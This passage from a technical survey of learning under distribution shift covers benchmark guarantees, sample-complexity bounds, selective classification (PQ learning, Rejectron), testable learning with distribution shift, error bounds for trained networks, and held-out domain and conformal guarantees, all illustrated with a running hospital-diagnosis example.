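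In the table, γ = 25% allows one failure among the four sources. This readmits the ward classifier, which fails only at D, and weakens the guarantee for the new hospital from 6% to 25%. The admission note remains excluded because it fails at both C and D. Since the relaxed set contains the strict one, relaxing the benchmark can only weaken the guarantee, but the learner then needs far less data.

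### How many labelled examples each benchmark needs

For k sources and a class of VC dimension d, the strict benchmark needs a total number of labelled source examples on the order of

β/(β − α)² × k × (d + log(1/δ)).

For γ between 1/k and 1/4, the relaxed benchmark needs on the order of

β/(β − α)² × (1/γ) × (d + log(1/δ)).

Dwork and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, these numbers are enough for any class and necessary for some. The first factor is roughly the number of patients needed to tell an error rate of α from one of β. For rates of 5% and 10%, it is 0.10/0.05² = 40.

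With 50 sources and d = 100, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the confidence term, the strict benchmark needs 40 × 50 × 100 = 200,000 examples, or 4,000 from each hospital. With γ = 0.1, the relaxed one needs 40 × 10 × 100 = 40,000. With 500 sources, the strict figure rises to two million, but the relaxed figure stays at 40,000. The choice of β also matters:

| β, with α = 5% | Strict benchmark | Relaxed benchmark, γ = 0.1 |
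|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,000,000 | 600,000 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 15% | 75,000 | 15,000 |

A lower β keeps fewer classifiers in the benchmark set, which can improve the guarantee, but it requires the learner to measure errors more precisely. Neither formula contains ε, so allowing an extra 10 or 20 percentage points of error at the target doesn't reduce the amount of source data needed in the worst case.

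### Why the strict benchmark is expensive

The learner can meet the strict benchmark by returning any classifier whose measured error at every source is below a cut-off halfway between α and β, here 7.5%. With enough patients from each hospital, the measured error of f* is below the cut-off at every source, and every classifier with a true error above 10% at some source has a measured error above it there. The returned classifier is then in the benchmark set, so its error on any target is at most that of the set's worst member.

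The proof that some classes need this much data uses an example in which the learner has to find one reliable test among a huge number. Each patient has a long list of positive or negative test results, and each classifier predicts from a single test. One test, t, is wrong for a share α of patients at every hospital. The other tests form k groups, one for each hospital. Each test in a hospital's group is wrong for slightly more than a share β of patients at that hospital and for a share α at every other hospital. The benchmark set contains only the classifier that uses t.

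All the tests in the first group are equally accurate at the other hospitals, so only records from the first hospital help the learner tell t from them. With about 2^d/k tests in each group, finding t takes on the order of β/(β − α)² × d records, and the learner needs that many from every hospital.

In this example, the correct label on the target is always the result of test t, and every other test is right half the time. Any classifier with an error below 25% is therefore enough to identify t, so the learner needs all this data even though the benchmark's error on the target is zero. Choosing the next hospital based on earlier records does not help, nor does returning a classifier outside the class.

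### How the relaxed benchmark saves data

With 50 sources and γ = 0.1, a classifier may fail at five hospitals, so the learner has to reject only classifiers that fail at six or more. One method checks a classifier's average error on every group of six hospitals. A classifier that must be rejected has an average error above 10% in at least one group, while f* has an average error of at most 5% in every group. There are about 15.9 million groups, but each patient's record counts toward every group that includes their hospital, and the required sample size grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

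When there are many hospitals, that logarithm is large and a second method needs less data. It repeatedly picks a random hospital, draws a small batch of patients and records which classifiers have an error above 7.5% in the batch. After many batches, it returns the classifier that exceeded this cut-off least often. In the proof, the batches are large enough that f* exceeds the cut-off in at most 0.4% of them, while any classifier that fails at six hospitals exceeds it in at least 10.5%. The number of batches needed to detect this difference depends on γ rather than k, so in a very large network the learner can skip most hospitals. Both methods assume that the learner can search the whole class, so they save data but not computing time.

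Dwork and colleagues also show that the factor 1/γ is necessary. They take eight hospitals from the difficult example for the strict task and make at least six copies of each, for a total of 50. A classifier that fails at one of the original hospitals fails at all of its copies, which is at least six sources, so the relaxed benchmark for the 50 hospitals is the same as the strict benchmark for the original eight. The relaxed task therefore needs as much data as a strict task with eight sources, about 32,000 examples by the same rough calculation.

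### Learning only for the observed domains

*Multi-distribution learning* seeks a predictor that does well on the k observed domains, with no guarantee for others. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that this takes only about (d + k)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) independently reaches nearly the same bound. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, going from 50 to 100 sources raises the number of examples from 60,000 to 80,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while the strict benchmark's requirement would double.

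Zhang and colleagues' method works in rounds. Each round finds a good classifier for the current mixture of sources, then gives more weight to the sources where that classifier does badly and draws more examples from those that gain weight. The final predictor picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds. This randomness is important because, as they prove, a learner that must return a single classifier from the class can need on the order of dk/ε² examples.

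A random choice among classifiers can do well at every source even if none is in the benchmark set. Suppose one classifier has an error of 0% at half the source hospitals and 10% at the rest, and another does the reverse. Choosing between them at random gives an expected error of 5% at every source hospital. With β = 6%, both classifiers are outside the benchmark set, so the source data don't guarantee that the random choice does as well at a new hospital as the worst member of that set.

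The learner can turn the random predictor into a member of the benchmark set if the class contains every majority vote among its own members and β is more than 2α. When a vote is wrong, at least half the voters are wrong, so its error is at most twice their average error. The strict benchmark then needs only about (d + k)/(β − 2α)² examples, which is 15,000 instead of about 44,000 when d = 100, k = 50, α = 5% and β = 20%. Thresholds on one lab value satisfy the condition on the class, because a majority vote among thresholds is another threshold, but straight-line rules on two lab values don't, because a vote among several lines can produce a bent boundary.

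### A small labelled sample from the target

Suppose the new hospital can supply some diagnoses before the learner collects source data. Dwork and colleagues prove that these don't reduce the amount of source data needed in the worst case until their number reaches the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which is enough for the hospital to train its own model without the sources. With d = 100 and ε = 5%, that is about 40,000 patients. If every classifier in the benchmark set makes no errors at the target, the threshold falls to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, or about 2,000 patients.

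The proof makes the target's labels noisy. With ε = 5%, the label agrees with test t for 70% of the target's patients and with any other test for half of them. One labelled patient gives little information about which of the about 2^d tests is t.

This is a worst-case result, so a small target sample may still help with an ordinary class of classifiers. Even a sample too small to train a better classifier can show whether the returned one is good enough.

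### When the domains are random draws

If the sources and the target are random draws from one population of hospitals, the relaxed benchmark also gives an absolute guarantee. A classifier that does well at 90% of the sampled hospitals should do well at about 90% of new ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every classifier in the relaxed benchmark set has an error above β + η at no more than a fraction

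γ + C(√(γa) + a)

of hospitals. Here η is a margin, C is a constant, and a shrinks roughly like G/k, where G is the domain shattering dimension from the earlier section on random draws.

The number of hospitals must therefore still grow with G, but the number of patients doesn't have to grow with the number of hospitals. With γ = 5%, α = 5%, β = 10% and d = 100, the total is about 80,000 labelled examples, whether 200 or 2,000 hospitals take part. The min-max method from earlier work by Dwork and colleagues needs about 40,000 examples per hospital to measure errors to within 5 points, or 8 million from 200 hospitals. This comparison doesn't prove that every method for the strict goal needs so much data. The method that needs less data also has a limitation, since its bound on the share of bad hospitals can't fall below γ.

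This guarantee can be useful even when the competitive one is uninformative. Suppose the benchmark set has 20 members, and each fails completely at a different 5% of hospitals. At every hospital, the worst member then has 100% error, so the competitive bound is uninformative everywhere. But whichever member the learner returns fails at only 5% of hospitals, and this guarantee can account for that because of the random-draw assumption.

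### What the source data can test

The learner can use source data to test whether f* exists, as with the universal predictor in the random-draw setting. If one classifier passes the 7.5% cut-off at every source, then with high probability its true error is at most 10% at every source, which places it in the strict benchmark set. The guarantee then holds for that classifier even if no classifier meets the 5% standard. The assumption that f* exists is needed only to ensure that the learner finds a classifier to return.

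Whether the bound is small at the target depends heavily on the hypothesis class and can't be checked from the source data. A rich class is likely to contain some f*, but it may also contain classifiers that match f* on the sources and differ from it elsewhere, like Dong and Ma's pairs of neural networks. Restricting the class, for example to additive functions, can make the bound much smaller, but this again requires an assumption about how the true rule extends to new patients.

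Unlabelled records from the new hospital can show how often the classifiers in the benchmark set disagree about its patients. If two of them disagree about 30% of patients, at least one of the two must be wrong about 15% or more. If the classifiers hardly disagree, they may all be right or all be wrong.

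## Checking unlabelled target data before predicting

Suppose the new hospital sends its patients' measurements, without diagnoses, before anyone uses the classifier there. Suppose also that the learner may refuse to diagnose some of these patients, or refuse the whole hospital. With these two changes, researchers can prove guarantees that hold no matter how the hospital's patients differ from those at the sources.

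The proofs start from a short calculation. If two classifiers disagree about at most 3% of the new hospital's patients, and the first is wrong about at most 5%, then the second is wrong about at most 8%, because whenever it is wrong, either the two disagree or the first is wrong too. Unlabelled records are enough to measure the 3%, but the 5% is harder to establish because nobody knows which classifiers do well at the new hospital.

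The learner can get around this by comparing its classifier h with every classifier in the class that fits the source data, a set much like the benchmark sets of the previous section. If h disagrees with each of them about at most 3% of the new patients, and at least one of them has an error of at most 5% on those patients, then h has an error of at most 8%, even if the learner doesn't know which one that is. If h disagrees with some of them about many patients, the source data don't determine those patients' diagnoses, and the learner can refuse to predict.

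A learner that refuses everyone never makes a mistake, so a useful guarantee must also limit refusals.

### Refusing individual patients

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced a model called *PQ learning*, where P is the source distribution and Q the target. One unknown rule from a class of VC dimension d gives the correct label on both, but P and Q can otherwise be any two distributions. The learner returns a classifier h and a set of inputs on which to use it. The guarantee bounds two quantities:

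- the probability that a random target patient gets a wrong diagnosis, where a refusal doesn't count as wrong
- the probability that the learner refuses a random *source* patient

Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train h on the labelled source records.
2. Among classifiers that agree with h on every source record, find the one that disagrees with h about the most target patients not yet refused.
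3. If it disagrees about more than a share ε of all target patients, refuse every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose patients are ill if a lab value lies between two unknown limits. At the source, ill patients have values from 5 to 7, and healthy ones have values up to 3 or from 9 upwards. Training might give the rule "ill from 5 to 7", but the rule "ill from 3.1 to 8.9" fits the source records equally well. If 40% of the new hospital's patients fall in the two gaps between these rules, Rejectron declines to predict for them. It then stops, because all rules that fit the source data agree about everyone else.

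The error bound holds because the true rule is a candidate in step 2. When Rejectron stops, the patients it has not refused and on whom h disagrees with the true rule therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the target sample. Each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never refuses a source record from its training data and, by a standard VC argument, will rarely refuse new source patients either.

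With n labelled source records and n unlabelled target records, the source refusal rate is at most ε* and the target error at most 2ε*, with probability 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10 and δ = 5%, 100,000 records of each kind give bounds of about 10% on refusals and 20% on errors. A million of each lower these bounds to 3.4% and 6.8%. In ordinary learning without noise, the error falls roughly like d/n, which is much faster than √(d/n). Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some classes require the slower rate in this setting, even with unlimited unlabelled target records.

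The target sample matters because a group of patients can be suspicious even when each of them looks normal. If no source patient is ill, patients in any narrow gap between two neighbouring source values could still be ill. A learner that refused to predict in every such gap would refuse nearly everyone. With the target sample, the learner refuses only in the gaps that contain many target patients.

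In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten letters, found one image of each letter that it misclassified, and filled half the test set with nearly identical copies of those images. SelectiveNet, a method that learns when to refuse to predict from source data alone, failed on the copies. A simplified version of their approach trains a second classifier to tell source images from target images, and refuses to predict on those that look most like target images. Most of the images it refused were copies.

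### Why the learner may refuse too much

In PQ learning, the limit on refusals at the target depends on how much the target inputs differ from the source inputs. If the source hospital treats only adults and the new one only children, the learner may have to refuse everyone. The target refusal rate is at most the source refusal rate plus the total variation distance between the two input distributions, which is 1 when they don't overlap. A different bound applies if no kind of patient is more than three times as common at the target as at the source. A learner that refuses 2% of source patients then refuses at most 6% of target patients.

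Refusals can also hide a high error rate among the patients the learner does diagnose. If it refuses 90% of target patients and misdiagnoses 2% of all target patients, one in five of its diagnoses is wrong.

The learner may refuse to diagnose patients whom h would diagnose correctly. A rich class contains classifiers that match h on the source records and differ from it almost everywhere else, so Rejectron may refuse most patients at a hospital even if they are only slightly unusual. These refusals fall most heavily on groups with few source records. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an unequal distribution of refusals can do harm, and say that collecting more diverse training data is better where possible.

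Noise makes the trade-off worse. Suppose the best classifier for both hospitals has an error of up to η at each. No learner can then guarantee that the target error and the source refusal rate are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

Rejectron also assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest errors on any dataset, which is computationally hard even for simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) replaced this with a weaker requirement, the ability to learn when only one of the two labels is noisy, and proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as that task. Rejectron was the main motivation for *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022).

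### Accepting or refusing a whole hospital

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for efficient algorithms by letting the learner refuse the whole target. In *testable learning with distribution shift* (TDS learning), the learner sees labelled source data and unlabelled target data. It either refuses or accepts and returns a classifier. It must meet two requirements, each with high probability:

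- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

In this basic version, the same rule labels both domains without noise, and that rule belongs to the class. The target's inputs can have any distribution, but the efficient algorithms assume that the source's inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian.

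The main method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of features. Suppose each patient has 20 tests, coded 1 for positive and −1 for negative. At the source, each test is positive for half the patients, independently of the others. A patient is ill if two particular tests, x1 and x2, are both positive, but the learner doesn't know which two tests matter. Coding ill as 1 and healthy as −1, the true rule is

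f = (x1 + x2 + x1x2 − 1)/2,

a polynomial of degree 2. The learner then does the following:

1. For every product of one to four different tests, compute its average over the target's patients. There are 6,195 such products, and at the source each has an average of zero.
2. Refuse the hospital if any of these averages differs from zero by more than a small tolerance.
3. Otherwise accept, fit the best polynomial of degree 2 to the source diagnoses, and predict "ill" wherever it is positive.

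The squared difference between two polynomials of degree 2 has degree at most 4, so its average depends only on the moments from step 1. If the mean squared difference between the fitted polynomial and the true rule is 1% at the source, it is also about 1% at the target. A wrong diagnosis requires a difference of at least 1, so the classifier misdiagnoses at most about 1% of the target's patients.

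Most rules aren't polynomials, so Klivans and colleagues use two polynomials, one never above the rule and one never below it, whose mean squared gap is small at the source. These *sandwiching polynomials* enclose the rule at every possible input, including those of the target's patients. If the moments match, the gap is small at the target too, so the fitted polynomial stays close to the rule there. The learner doesn't have to find the sandwiching polynomials, because the proof only requires that they exist.

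The polynomials' degree largely determines the running time. In this table, d is the number of features, and a linear rule predicts illness if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold.

| Class | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear rules through the centre of the data | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| All linear rules, no noise | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
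| All linear rules, with noise | Gaussian or independent yes-or-no tests | About d^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes, with noise | Independent yes-or-no tests | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

The first two rows use shortcuts. If the learner can determine a linear rule very precisely from the source data, only patients close to the boundary remain in doubt, and the learner can check that the target has few of them. This fails when the disease is so rare that every source patient is healthy, because the boundary could then lie in any direction. The learner then uses moments to check that the target has few extreme patients, and predicts "healthy" for everyone.

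Even a polynomial running time can be impractical. In the general theorem, sample averages must match the source moments to within ε/(100B²d^(4k)), where d is the number of tests, k is the polynomials' degree and B bounds their coefficients. With d = 20, k = 2, B = 1 and ε = 10%, the tolerance is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and measuring averages that precisely requires more than 10²⁶ patients. The general bound is therefore no practical guide to sample size, though a direct analysis of the two-test rule would give a far smaller number.

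Some classes need enormous samples whatever the method. For *monotone* rules, in which turning a test positive never changes a patient from ill to healthy, Klivans and colleagues prove that a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples when the number of tests, d, is large. For 1,000 tests, that is about a trillion examples. Ordinary learning of the same class takes roughly 2^√d time, which grows far more slowly. The same lower bound holds when the source is Gaussian and the rules are those under which the ill patients form a convex region.

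### How the two kinds of refusal relate

A learner that can refuse individual patients can also decide about a whole hospital, by refusing the hospital if it would refuse too many of the patients there. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that decides about whole hospitals can also be used to build one that refuses individual patients, provided it works with any source distribution. When the whole-hospital learner refuses a hospital, it has detected a difference between a source sample and a target sample of m patients each. Some test on a single patient must then tell source from target better than chance, by an amount on the order of 1/m.

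Combining many such tests divides the inputs into three types of region. In the first, the new learner accepts, so its classifier is safe to use. The second contains almost only target patients, for whom the learner refuses to predict. The third contains almost only source patients, so errors there barely affect the target.

The equivalence implies that, without assumptions about the source distribution, TDS learning of linear rules is at least as hard as ordinary learning of DNF formulas (rules such as "ill if tests 1 and 4 are positive, or tests 2, 3 and 7 are"). Finding an efficient algorithm for learning DNF formulas is a long-standing open problem. Klivans and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears for linear rules if the learner, before it sees the target, can ask for the correct label of any input it chooses, which in a hospital would require an expert who can diagnose invented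 patients.

### Tolerating small shifts

Completeness only guarantees that the test accepts when the two input distributions are identical, and those of two real hospitals never are. Tests that compare moments can reject a hospital over a tiny difference. For a lab value with a standard Gaussian distribution, the average fourth power is 3. If just 0.01% of the new hospital's patients have a value of 20, perhaps from typing errors, the average rises to about 19, even though those patients can add at most 0.01 percentage points to the error.

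*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) replaces equal moments with a one-sided condition. For every low-degree polynomial, the average of its square at the target may exceed the average at the source by at most a fixed factor. If some polynomial violates this, nearly all the patients with its most extreme values are unlike source patients, so the algorithm removes them and repeats the check. The resulting learners accept any hospital whose total variation distance from the source is at most on the order of ε. The paper also gives the first PQ learners for linear rules whose running time is polynomial in d for a fixed ε, assuming a standard source distribution such as a Gaussian.

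*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) makes the filter depend on the trained classifier. Its algorithm compares moments separately for patients classified as ill and patients classified as healthy. The sandwiching polynomials then need only a small average gap, whereas earlier PQ learners needed a small average squared gap. For DNF formulas with s terms and independent yes-or-no tests, the running time falls from about d^√s to d^O(log² s).

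Their bound also shows what a low refusal rate costs when the data are noisy. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest combined error on source and target, and let η now be the permitted refusal rate at the source. The target error is at most

err(f*, T) + (err(f*, S) + lowest source error in the class)/η + ε.

If all three errors are 1%, the bound is 11% plus ε when η is 20%, and 41% plus ε when η is 5%.

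### Neural networks

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to networks that predict a number, such as the length of a hospital stay. Listing all the moments would take too long, so the algorithm builds a shorter list of features from the source and target samples. It then uses fresh samples to check that these features vary together in nearly the same way in both domains.

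If the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a further technical condition, the algorithm runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units. For deeper networks with general activation functions, the running time includes a factor of roughly

2^(k^1.5 × 2^(t−1)/ε),

where k is the number of units in the first layer and t is the depth. With 100 units, a depth of 4 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 80,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore offers no practical way to certify a large network.

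This extension must also assume some limit on the size of the target labels, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove is necessary. If a tiny share of target patients stay for an extremely long time, the mean squared error can be arbitrarily large, and unlabelled records may not reveal this.

### The joint error remains

When no rule fits both hospitals perfectly, these guarantees include the joint error λ from the earlier distance bounds, the lowest combined error of any single classifier on source and target. Klivans and colleagues adapt the earlier argument about reversed diagnoses to prove that λ can't be removed. In their version, the new hospital's measurements match the source's exactly, and its diagnoses either follow the source's rule, so λ is 0, or are all reversed, so λ is 1.

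The learner receives the same data in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept in the first case, so it also accepts in the second. A classifier with an error of 1% in the first case has an error of 99% in the second. A valid bound must therefore be close to 100% when λ is 1, and no bound of the form cλ + ε with c below 1 can hold for small ε. Refusing individual patients doesn't help, because the learner is allowed to refuse only a few source patients and the target's patients look the same.

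Reducing the multiple of λ is still worthwhile. The general moment-matching theorem allows an error of 32λ + ε, which is 64% plus ε when λ is only 2%. Later work reduced this to λ plus the lowest source error in the class, plus ε. Stavropoulos removes the source error as well, with a condition called *shift multiaccuracy*. For every classifier f in the class, the learner's predictor h must satisfy

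Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x) at the target] ≤ err(f, S) + ε.

Source labels and unlabelled target data are enough to check this condition. The error bound then follows from the calculation at the start of this section, with the condition applied to f*, the classifier with the lowest combined error. The predictor h is wrong about a target patient only if f* is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most err(f*, T) + err(f*, S) + ε = λ + ε. If the two hospitals are identical and the best classifier has an error of 4%, the bound falls from 12% to 8%, plus ε in both cases. In general, h must make some of its predictions at random.

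The stricter condition makes learning at least as hard as ordinary learning with noise. For linear rules and Gaussian source data, Stavropoulos proves that algorithms that use the data only through estimated averages, as most standard methods do, need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time. The best known algorithm takes about d^O(1/ε²) time.

### Bounding the error of a trained network

The search in Rejectron's second step can also give an error estimate for an existing network. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the network on source data and disagree with it on target data. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's disagreement rate with the network on the target minus that on the source. Their bound is

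target error ≤ source error + disagreement discrepancy + sampling term.

Suppose a network has a source error of 8%, and the best critic disagrees with it on 1% of source patients and 16% of target patients. The bound is then 8% + (16% − 1%) = 23%, plus the sampling term. With 5,000 patients from each hospital and 99% confidence, that term adds 4.8 percentage points. With 68 target examples, as in some of the paper's tests, it adds more than 18 points.

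The bound contains no λ because it assumes that the true labels, treated as another critic's predictions, have a discrepancy no larger than that of the critic the method found. The true labels' discrepancy is exactly the network's target error minus its source error, so apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The assumption fails if the new hospital has the same distribution of measurements but reversed diagnoses, because every critic then has a discrepancy of zero while the true labels have one of 84%.

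Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chooses the true labels to make the network fail. The critics in their method are linear classifiers on top of the network's learned features or its final scores. Earlier experiments suggest that such classifiers can be accurate even under large shifts, so there is a good chance that one of them has a discrepancy as large as the real one.

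The bound was tested on 11 image datasets. The table gives the share of tests in which the true error was no higher than the bound or estimate, and the average distance between the two. It leaves out networks trained to make source and target data look alike. The last row shows a method by Garg and colleagues that estimates accuracy from the network's confidence.

| Method | True error no higher | Average distance |
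|---|---|---|
| Critic uses all learned features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic uses final scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Critic uses final scores, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 points |
| Confidence-based estimate | 30.0% | 6.7 points |

The confidence-based estimate is closer on average but usually understates the error. A hospital that needs an upper limit would do better with a bound from the first two rows, but these are 15 and 28 points from the true error and may lead it to reject a good classifier.

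The method is less reliable for networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable. Such training makes it hard for a critic to behave differently in the two domains, even if the true labelling differs between them. For these networks, the bound based on final scores held in only 75% of tests.

### Several source hospitals

All these methods assume a single labelled source distribution. The simplest way to use data from three hospitals is to pool their records, which widens the range of patients the learner has seen. If one hospital treats only adults and another only children, a learner that uses either hospital's records alone may refuse to predict for half the patients at a general hospital, while one that uses the pooled records may not need to refuse any.

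Pooling also weakens the guarantees. A limit on refusals applies only to the pool as a whole, so a learner that refuses 2% of pooled patients may refuse 20% of those from a source that supplied a tenth of the records. In TDS learning, completeness covers only targets that match the pool, so the learner may refuse a new hospital whose patients are exactly like one source's. The efficient algorithms may not apply either, since a mixture of Gaussian distributions is generally not Gaussian.

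The joint error can rise too. Suppose a classifier has an error of 2% at hospital A and at the target, but 30% at hospital B, where the measurements mean something different. Its source and target errors add up to 4% if A is the only source and 18% if the source is an equal pool of A and B.

None of the works above uses the separation between sources to prove a better bound. Goldwasser and colleagues do have a result for several target domains. They mix unlabelled samples from k targets with unlabelled source data and run a PQ learner once, with its permitted error ε divided by k + 1. The source refusal rate and the errors on all k targets then add up to at most ε.

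The definition of TDS learning directly gives a simple way to use separate sources. With three source hospitals, one can run the learner once on each, with a third of the permitted failure probability each time, and accept the new hospital if any run accepts it. A new hospital that matches any one of the sources will then very probably pass. However, each classifier learns from only one hospital's records.

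Keeping the sources separate makes no difference to Rejectron when there is no noise, because a classifier that makes no mistakes on the pooled data makes none at any source. With noise, separating them could help. A classifier with errors of 0%, 0% and 15% at three equally large hospitals has an average error of 5%, so a pooled search might keep it as a candidate. Requiring an error of at most 6% at each hospital would exclude it. With fewer candidates to disagree with h, the learner would refuse fewer patients. The error guarantee would then require that some classifier meets the 6% limit at every source and also does well at the target, but source data can test only whether a classifier meets the limit.

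## Testing on held-out domains, and what benchmarks show

Even if nobody can verify a theorem's assumptions, a team can test its finished classifier at hospitals that supplied no training data. If those hospitals are a random sample of the hospitals where people will use the classifier, the test itself provides a guarantee, whatever method produced the classifier.

### What held-out domains certify

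As before, a classifier passes at a hospital if its error there is at most 30%. The calculation is the same as for a single relation chosen in advance. If the classifier fails at more than 5% of the hospitals in the population, the probability that it passes at all 59 randomly drawn hospitals is below 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Passing at all 59 therefore gives 95% confidence that it fails at no more than 5% of hospitals in the population.

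| Held-out hospitals, all passed | Share of hospitals where it may fail (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or the richness of its class. Training hospitals give weaker evidence because the learner chose the classifier because it did well on them. If the learner chose from 1,000 candidates, the earlier calculation requires 194 training hospitals for the 5% limit. A large neural network could require more hospitals than exist.

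The advantage disappears if the team keeps reusing the same held-out hospitals. A team that tests 20 versions and keeps one that passes at every hospital needs 117 hospitals. A team that tests a single version but allows one failure needs 93. If the team retrains the classifier on data that includes the held-out records, the new classifier has no certificate.

The calculation also assumes that the team knows the true error at each hospital. With about 1,400 diagnosed patients from each of the 59 hospitals, the team can be 95% confident that no true error is more than 5 points above the measured one. With only 100 random patients from each, if all 59 hospitals pass, the team can still make the weaker claim that a new hospital would have at least a 95% chance of passing the same 100-patient test.

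### Prediction sets calibrated across domains

A model that is too often wrong can give a less specific answer, such as a list of possible diagnoses or a range for the length of stay. *Conformal prediction* uses held-out data to decide how large this list or range, called a prediction set, must be to contain the truth with a chosen probability. The ordinary version assumes that the held-out patients and the new patient are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. This assumption fails when the new patient comes from a new hospital.

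Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, require only that the hospitals be exchangeable. Suppose a model predicts length of stay. Their split method works as follows:

1. Train the model on some of the hospitals.
2. At each remaining hospital, find the distance from the prediction within which 95% of patients' actual stays fall.
3. Sort these distances and use one of the largest as the margin at new hospitals.

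With nine calibration hospitals, a new hospital's distance is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it is the largest with probability 10%. If the largest of the nine calibration distances is 6 days, the range "prediction plus or minus 6 days" covers at least 95% of the new hospital's patients with probability at least 90%. With eight calibration hospitals, the largest distance is enough with probability only 8/9 (88.9%), so the method has to return an unlimited range to guarantee 90%. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 calibration domains, a 95% guarantee at least 19, and a 99% guarantee at least 99.

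Nine is far fewer than the 29 hospitals in the table because the 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration hospitals. A team might draw nine unusually easy hospitals, and there is a 5% chance of a draw whose ranges fall short at more than 28% of new hospitals.

Earlier methods by Dunn et al. and Lee et al. aim instead to cover one random patient from a new hospital with probability 90%. A method can meet this goal by covering every patient at 90% of hospitals and none at the rest. The split version of Lee et al.'s method needs at least nine calibration hospitals. With nine, its margin is the largest prediction error of any calibration patient. With 99, the margin has to cover only about 91% of calibration patients, counting each hospital equally.

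When there are few hospitals, setting some aside for calibration leaves even fewer for training. Duchi and colleagues' second method trains one model per hospital on all the other hospitals, then measures the distance at the one left out. At a new hospital, the range runs from the lowest of these models' predictions minus the margin to the highest plus the margin. This uses every hospital for both training and calibration, but the range widens when the models disagree.

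Duchi and colleagues tested both methods on predictions of dopamine concentration from 15 electrodes, each a separate domain with about 20,000 measurements. They trained on five electrodes at a time. The split method leaves only two or three of these for calibration, so the lowest failure rate it can support is 25% to 33%. They set the permitted rate at 33% because lower rates gave ranges covering every possible value, from 0 to 2,000. The leave-one-out method gave narrower ranges for the electrodes, but the split method gave smaller prediction sets when they trained on 50 of 219 wildlife cameras.

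Both methods achieved the guaranteed coverage, but a single unusual domain can make the sets large everywhere. Duchi and colleagues reduce this problem by using a small labelled sample from the target to check whether the target is unusual. They also show that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for each particular domain.

### Learning to predict sets

In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) train a model to predict sets of labels, whereas conformal methods add sets to a model that is already trained. A model passes at a hospital if, for every diagnosis, its sets include that diagnosis for at least, say, 90% of the patients who have it. They study how many source hospitals are enough to ensure that a model that passes at all of them also passes at most new ones.

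Their first answer is that for linear rules on two or more features, no number of source hospitals is enough for every population. As in the work of Dwork and colleagues on random draws, the number needed depends on how many hospitals a class of rules can shatter. A class shatters a set of hospitals if, for any group chosen from the set, some rule in the class passes at that group and fails at the rest. Linear rules on one feature can shatter at most twice as many hospitals as there are labels, but with two or more features there is no limit.

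The shattered hospitals can be very artificial. Suppose every rule under consideration misses just under 10% of the ill patients at each hospital. Suppose also that every possible group of hospitals has a tiny cluster of additional ill patients who occur only at those hospitals, and that the clusters lie along a curve so that a straight-line rule can miss any one of them and no other. Missing a cluster raises the miss rate to just over 10% at exactly the hospitals in its group. With 20 hospitals, each hospital has more than 500,000 clusters, so on average a cluster holds less than 0.0002% of that hospital's ill patients. Dwork and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a margin between passing and failing, so their dimension is finite for the same kind of rule.

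Tsibulsky and colleagues instead restrict the hospitals. They assume that the features of patients with a given diagnosis have a Gaussian distribution whose average can differ freely between hospitals, but whose covariance matrix can change only by a scale factor. With L labels and d features, the number of source hospitals needed is then on the order of

L²(d + log(L/δ))/ε²,

where ε is the permitted share of failing hospitals. For two labels, ten features, ε = 10% and 95% confidence, this is about 5,500, ignoring constants. The held-out test needs 29 for the same limit because it concerns one finished model, while the theorem covers every linear rule at once.

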